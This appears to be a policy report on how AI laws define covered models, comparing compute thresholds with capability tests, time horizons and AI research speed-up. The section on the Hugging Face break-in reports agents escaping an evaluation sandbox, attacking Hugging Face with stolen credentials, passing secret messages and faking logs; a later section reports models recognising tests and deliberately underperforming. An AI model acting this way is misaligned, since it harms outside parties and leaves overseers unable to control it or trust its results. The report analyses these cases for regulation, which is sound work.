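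Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training material produced by a computer) if this work is meant to improve the model before release. California's SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

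Adding up all the compute used to train a model can produce odd results when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a firm downloads a model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and uses another 6 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, so on a literal reading of SB 53 the firm has made a frontier model, although it did only 6% of the computing. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by treating a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

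Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should count only pre-training compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a count that included fine-tuning would need repeated updates. The share was also small for DeepSeek-V3, where further training took about 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours.

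That argument is weaker now. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as having used about as much compute as pre-training, so counting only pre-training would miss about half of the total. The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate with the simple formula, because the model generates many attempts and the developer may train on only some of them.

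### The thresholds compared

The main thresholds are at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended in March 2026) | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
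| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House (July 2026 text) | 10²⁶ | Proposed, since revised |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | 10²⁵ | Circulated to congressional offices |

Lawmakers have explained these numbers mostly by pointing to the models that existed at the time. The European Commission said in December 2023 that 10²⁵ captured the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American order's 10²⁶ was higher than the compute of any model then known, so it was aimed at the next generation. California's lawmakers used the same number in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53. The American task force calculated its mass threshold for drones from an amount of harm, but none of these compute thresholds came with such a calculation.

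The 2023 order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, which generally need much less compute than general-purpose ones.

A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament.

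California can change its definition only through a new statute. The proposed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would instead have let a state agency set the compute thresholds from 2027, including a separate one for fine-tuned models.

Under SB 53, a developer that reaches only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. A developer that also passes a revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

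New York's lawmakers first wrote a more complicated definition. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version of the RAISE Act that combined 10²⁶ operations with training costs of about $100 million. That version also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million, a provision meant for models distilled from frontier models. The March 2026 amendments brought the law closer to California's, which also inspired Illinois's SB 315, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

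All three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. A Michigan bill described by Reason Foundation uses spending thresholds instead of compute, covering anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses the same training-compute threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that its sponsor outlined a revised version in November, which adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more powerful successor. Three other House members announced a separate SAFE AI Act the same day.

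### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler call training compute the best available first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A developer has to decide roughly how many parameters and tokens to use before it reserves chips, so it can estimate the training compute months before anyone can test the finished model. Companies that rent out computing power can also check how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods.

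A regulator could verify a developer's compute figure through its cloud provider, but the law does not yet make much use of this. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, while SB 1047 would also have put some on compute providers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 doesn't require the cloud provider to report the developer's figure.

Fast growth in training compute makes small counting errors less important. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who miscounted its total by a factor of two would misjudge the date its models cross a threshold by only about six months.

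A compute threshold also spares most small firms, because compute is expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, and 10²⁵ operations cost $14 million. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but the tenfold difference shows how much the choice of threshold matters to a start-up.

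Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. This is a good argument against large cuts but not against small ones. Early research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as developers use more compute, found roughly this relationship:

error ∝ compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Reducing a training run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations would raise the model's error by only about 0.5%. A developer could therefore stay just under the threshold, as banks do at $10 billion, and give up almost nothing. Even a tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by only about 11%, although a small change in this kind of error can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

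### Gaining ability without more training

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that scaling laws predict a model's error on its training task much better than they predict particular abilities. Heim and Koessler replied that the paper lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which as a first filter only have to identify models for further study.

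One of Hooker's examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The models differ less in training compute than in size, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute.

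Distillation makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer uses a model with 37 billion active parameters to generate a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 7.4 × 10²² operations in all. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 4.8 × 10²². Even if the regulator counts the compute used to generate the text, the total is about 1.2 × 10²³, just over 1% of the European threshold. The smaller model will not match the larger one in everything, but it may acquire a particular dangerous skill from it.

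Reasoning training can also weaken the link between compute and ability. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less training compute than the older GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again.

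Developers and users can make a model more capable after training ends. A model uses about 100 times as much inference compute when it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering as when it writes 1,000, but its training compute stays the same. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that developers could cut training compute to about a tenth without losing performance if they used somewhat more than ten times as much inference compute. Tools also make a model more capable, since a model that can run code doesn't need to do every calculation itself.

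These objections count more against using compute to judge how dangerous a model is than against using it to decide which developers must report to a regulator. The companies with the largest training runs usually also have the best reasoning methods and build the strongest small models, so regulators can use a threshold to identify the right company by its largest model, though the threshold can still miss other models the company releases.

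### How fast a threshold weakens

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the ability needs:

compute needed = original compute / r<sup>t</sup>

The table applies this to an ability that originally took 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
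| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

A threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given ability is at the low end of current estimates, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a median of about tenfold. Even at the slower rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train when the American order was published in October 2023 would take only slightly more in October 2026 than DeepSeek-V3 did, which is well below the European threshold.

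DeepSeek-V3 is evidence of how quickly this can happen. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute. One pair of models can't establish a yearly rate, especially when their designs differ so much, but a regulator using the European threshold would have presumed systemic risk only for Llama, the weaker model.

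Forecasters expect more models to cross each threshold. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, which broadly agrees with Kumar and Manning's forecast. Both forecasts depend on developers continuing to put much of their growing compute into training individual models. If developers use more of it for inference or for many small models, fewer models will cross the thresholds.

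A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the number of covered models steadier than a fixed one would. Hooker suggested covering a top percentage of the models released in a given period, while Kumar and Manning tested a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Either method needs an up-to-date list of training runs. A developer might not know how much compute its rivals had used, so it could not be sure before training whether the law would cover its model. A regulator could fix this by collecting the compute figures in confidence and publishing the threshold for the coming year.

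### The Hugging Face break-in

An accident during an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was the first prominent test of California's new law. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service for fetching software packages.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test. They used stolen credentials and other methods to break into its systems, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected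 and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own test.

According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, but it limited the investigators to an 18-day period from late June to mid-July.

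The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models* requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It recognises four kinds of incident. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He meant the law's definition of an incident, not a level of training compute.

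| Incident that developers must report | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
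| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents faked logs, but during a test |

The first three did not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. The fourth might have applied. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. It had not asked the agents to fake logs or leave the sandbox, so someone could argue that the exception did not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgment.

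The state could not have judged how serious this incident was from training compute. The hazard came from running hundreds of agents with the safety filters off and a flawed barrier between them and the internet, none of which changes a model's training compute. A compute threshold could at most have identified OpenAI as a company to watch. California made the reporting duty depend mostly on actual harm, which appears only after precautions have failed.

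The state had another possible source of warning. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But the summaries cover only what the developer has assessed. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

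The FRONTIER Act would lower the threshold for reporting incidents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One of these is losing control of a model, so a developer would probably have to report a similar escape even if nobody was hurt.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's attorney general sued the company on November 16, alleging that its products lacked adequate safeguards, as Holtzclaw reports in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

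### California's November report

Two days later, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom had commissioned. Under its proposals, as described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, and developers would have to report more kinds of safety incident.

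If some standards apply to every company, the choice of compute threshold matters less. But the state still has to decide which models need the most expensive checks, and checks during training need a trigger that can be measured before the model is finished. The report also discusses how the law defines the models it covers. The Department of Technology must make its own recommendation on that definition by January 1.

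A cap on recursive self-improvement would require a different measure of compute. A company could use enormous amounts of inference compute to run AI systems that do AI research, without training any single model above 10²⁶ operations. Hashim and colleagues mention one option, limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research and development. To enforce this limit, inspectors would have to know what each job on the company's chips was for, which is much harder to verify than the company's total compute.

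The proposals need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with lawmakers on them from January, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic's draft federal bill would set the training-compute threshold for large developers at 10²⁵ operations. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had turned its published policy ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

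David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the threshold in October, writing that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he added that compliance costs would burden smaller developers more than they would rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the training compute of the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

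Sacks is right that many more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations than 10²⁶, and more will be able to as chips get cheaper. But a threshold that applies only to large developers would exempt a start-up until it became large. The objection therefore depends on the number of operations, how the bill defines "large", and whether that definition changes with the industry.

In early December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws that popularised the formula of six operations per parameter and token. If his figure counts everything that SB 53 counts, most of these models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although Claude models are among the most capable in the world. SB 53 would then not require Anthropic to report incidents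 involving those models, including fatal ones.

McCandlish's statement and the figure of 10²⁷ can both be true. The few Claude models above 10²⁶ may be the largest ones, other companies may use more compute, or the two figures may count different stages of training. Outsiders cannot tell which without the developers' records. This weakens one of the main arguments for compute, that outsiders could verify it in principle, because that is of little use to them if nobody has to disclose the number.

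The statement is a good reason to lower the American threshold, but at a yearly improvement of three to ten times, a tenfold cut to 10²⁵ operations would make up for only one or two years of progress. A relative threshold would do worse here. If the largest run uses about 10²⁷ operations, a threshold at a tenth of that is 10²⁶, and most of the 2026 Claude models would still be below it.

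## Scores on tests of dangerous capability

A test of what models can do would cover the Claude models that a compute threshold misses. Capability is closer to the hazard than compute is, because a model can't do harm it isn't capable of. But capability doesn't fully determine the hazard, since a working filter makes a model that can explain how to make a poison less dangerous.

The drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can test partly trained versions, though later training may add abilities. By the time the final results arrive, the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that progress looks faster when an analysis includes unreleased models that companies use internally.

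### How companies turn results into tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that describes dangerous abilities and the protections the company will add if a model has them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow one, but lets them choose their own thresholds. The OpenAI entries below are based on its April 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind entry is based on its September 2025 framework.

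| Company | Level | What puts a model there | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | For example, it could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon | Better security for the weights, and filters against misuse |
| OpenAI | High | It could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | It could open new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
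| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | For example, it could give significant help with a mass-casualty attack | Better security, and a review of the safety argument before release |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to leave time to prepare before a model reaches those levels.

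Each of these levels describes something a model could help a person do, rather than a test score, and the company decides whether its test results show that a model has reached the level. The companies can also rewrite the levels. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

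### From a test result to a filter

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because of the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In one of Anthropic's tests, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

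Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. That was sufficient under its policy, so the company added classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block help with such weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

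A safeguard can fail even when a test puts the model in the right tier. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator who checked only the model's tier during those months would have missed the gap.

### Tests in a single field

Domain tests each cover one dangerous field, so their scores relate most closely to a particular hazard. Most of these scores are simple percentages, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test.

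The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can hack simulated computer networks. One simulation takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

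A regulator can understand "takes over a company network without help" more easily than "scores 44%", which is a poor measure of how many people a model could help to hurt. But the simulation leaves out some of a real company's defenses, such as staff who notice an intruder and respond.

### Task length in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has three steps:

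1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. It uses estimates for the rest.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its horizon is two hours if it must succeed 50% of the time and 30 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time, so a law would have to specify which rate applies. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work without supervision.

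The newsletter Understanding AI gives the first five values below. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last, citing The Information.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a work week |

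When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

The values are less precise than the table suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because horizons grow quickly, an error of that size changes the date on which models cross a given line by only about four months, but it matters more to a developer whose new model is near the line. METR (2026) advises against reading much into a difference of 10% or 20% between models.

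The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

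expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

Here a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

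Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. It gave the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, 169, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave that model 166. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so existing scores can change when it adds results. A developer just below a legal threshold could end up above it without changing its model.

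A single figure also hides differences between fields. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The uncertainty is larger than either gap. In 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval of about 151.5 to 158.4.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units that are the same size all along its scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether a step from 150 to 151 on the index equals one from 170 to 171. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar problem with METR's time-horizon measure. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

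A fixed threshold only requires scores to rank models correctly, so uneven units are not a serious problem for it. They are a bigger problem for any rule about how fast capability is growing.

### Which scores a law could use

The index is the best candidate for a first filter. It requires little extra testing, since developers already publish many benchmark results, and a developer gains little by training for any one benchmark because the index combines many. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that the government measure capability with a similar figure, preferably including private benchmarks that developers can't prepare for. But a regulator can't tell from a high score whether a model is dangerous in biology or only excellent at mathematics, so the score could justify reporting and further tests but not much more.

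Domain tests are a better basis for expensive duties because each safeguard can be matched to a specific danger. A high biology score can trigger a requirement to filter content about biological weapons, without requiring anything of a model that is only good at hacking. A law that relied on these tests would need a separate threshold for each field, and it would miss dangers nobody had written a test for, as the EPA's list of chemicals missed ammonium nitrate.

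The time horizon is better suited to giving warning than to sorting models into levels of oversight. It has familiar units and shows roughly how fast agents are improving, but its tasks are not chosen for how much harm they could do. It is also easier to influence than the index. In 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. A developer that happened to train on similar tasks could have raised its model's score without making the model much more capable in general.

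### Tests that every strong model passes

Once strong models all do well on a test, it stops distinguishing between them, which researchers call saturation. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. That result could not have shown whether the model would fall above or below a legal threshold of 16 hours. METR warns on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

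Harder tests take longer to build and grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A task like this leaves room for models to improve. But while a computer can check whether a program runs, people have to judge whether a design is useful, and two graders may disagree.

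### Results that depend on the tester

A model's score also depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on its simulated networks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and had not levelled off. A gain of that size would raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. If the threshold were 12 steps, raising the token limit would move the model from the lower tier to the higher one.

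Testers can also raise a model's score by writing clearer instructions or giving the model better tools. METR tries several software setups on a small set of practice tasks before it runs the full test. A developer that wants a low score can skip this work, which is gaming in the strict sense. A law would therefore have to specify the testing effort as well as the score, and raise the required effort as computing gets cheaper for attackers.

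### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) uses 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. If one test transcript and one real transcript are picked at random, there is an 83% chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test higher. Random guessing would score 50%, and the human raters scored 92%.

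A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but some models deliberately do worse when they have a reason to, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document warning that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The model got 34% right, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well.

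Deliberate underperformance on a test is hard to detect. In a 2025 experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and others, one team trained some of five models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the suppressed ability, but it also improved some of the models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

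Outside testers therefore need more than a model's answers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR (2025) reports being more confident that the results were not misleading because of OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how the company had built and tested the model. Both checks depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

### What Volkswagen's cars did

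Car regulators had a similar problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and partly off on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

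Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. From 2017, the European Union added a similar road test to its approval process. On the road, new models could at first emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, and the EU later reduced the factor to 1.43. It allowed this margin partly because portable instruments are less accurate and road conditions vary.

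AI developers can copy part of this solution by measuring models at real work. OpenAI and Google have published such data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with time horizons inferred from benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

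In these comparisons, the models did better on the test than in real use. A hazard threshold based on such tests would err on the side of caution, by putting too many models in the higher tier. The gap may be smaller for hacking than for office work, because models improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, and an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

Road tests can expose a car that cheats on lab tests because it produces pollutants on every trip. Ordinary use reveals much less about whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low on a test, because most people never ask a model for help with a weapon. Testers also can't let a model attack a real hospital to find out whether it could. They can only make their tests more realistic and watch for misuse after release.

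### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since faster progress leaves less time to test each new model and prepare for it. A model crosses the threshold if it roughly doubles the pace of progress. No single test measures this effect, and the company can base its finding on either an observed or an expected speed-up.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests, signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR (2026) also reported trouble with its own comparison of how fast programmers work with and without AI. By early 2026, some programmers declined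 to take part or held back tasks.

In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report, where it estimated a speed-up of just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, though. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

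METR's staff then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, lists the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous year and a half.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, on the company's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
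| The same, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the first row, and AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. Whether Anthropic had passed the threshold could therefore depend on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or just the part due to AI. All of these figures assume that a point on the index means the same at 170 as at 150, which Lewis disputes.

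Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, and if so, publishing the material to show that AI research is too fast would be self-defeating. But without it, the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

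On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already passed the threshold.

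Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A threshold that includes expectations can take effect before the harm occurs, which is true of few of the other quantities. But an inspector can't repeat a forecast the way they can repeat a test, and a company with different expectations could have stayed in the lower tier on the same data.

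A regulator could leave less room for judgment by deciding in advance how to handle unclear evidence. If the rule placed a company in the higher tier whenever the 95% interval included 2, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have met that condition. Anthropic took a similar approach to biological weapons in 2025, when it added protections because it could not rule out the danger. The drawback is that imprecise measurements would put more companies in the higher tier, but that would also give companies a reason to measure more precisely.

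### Who should pay for testing

METR's time-horizon test takes about 1,000 attempts and usually at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious results for cheating. A trial measuring how much a model helps people with biological weapons also needs human participants and expert graders. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model like this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of tests on obviously harmless models. It proposes using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, and then using test results to decide which restrictions to impose.

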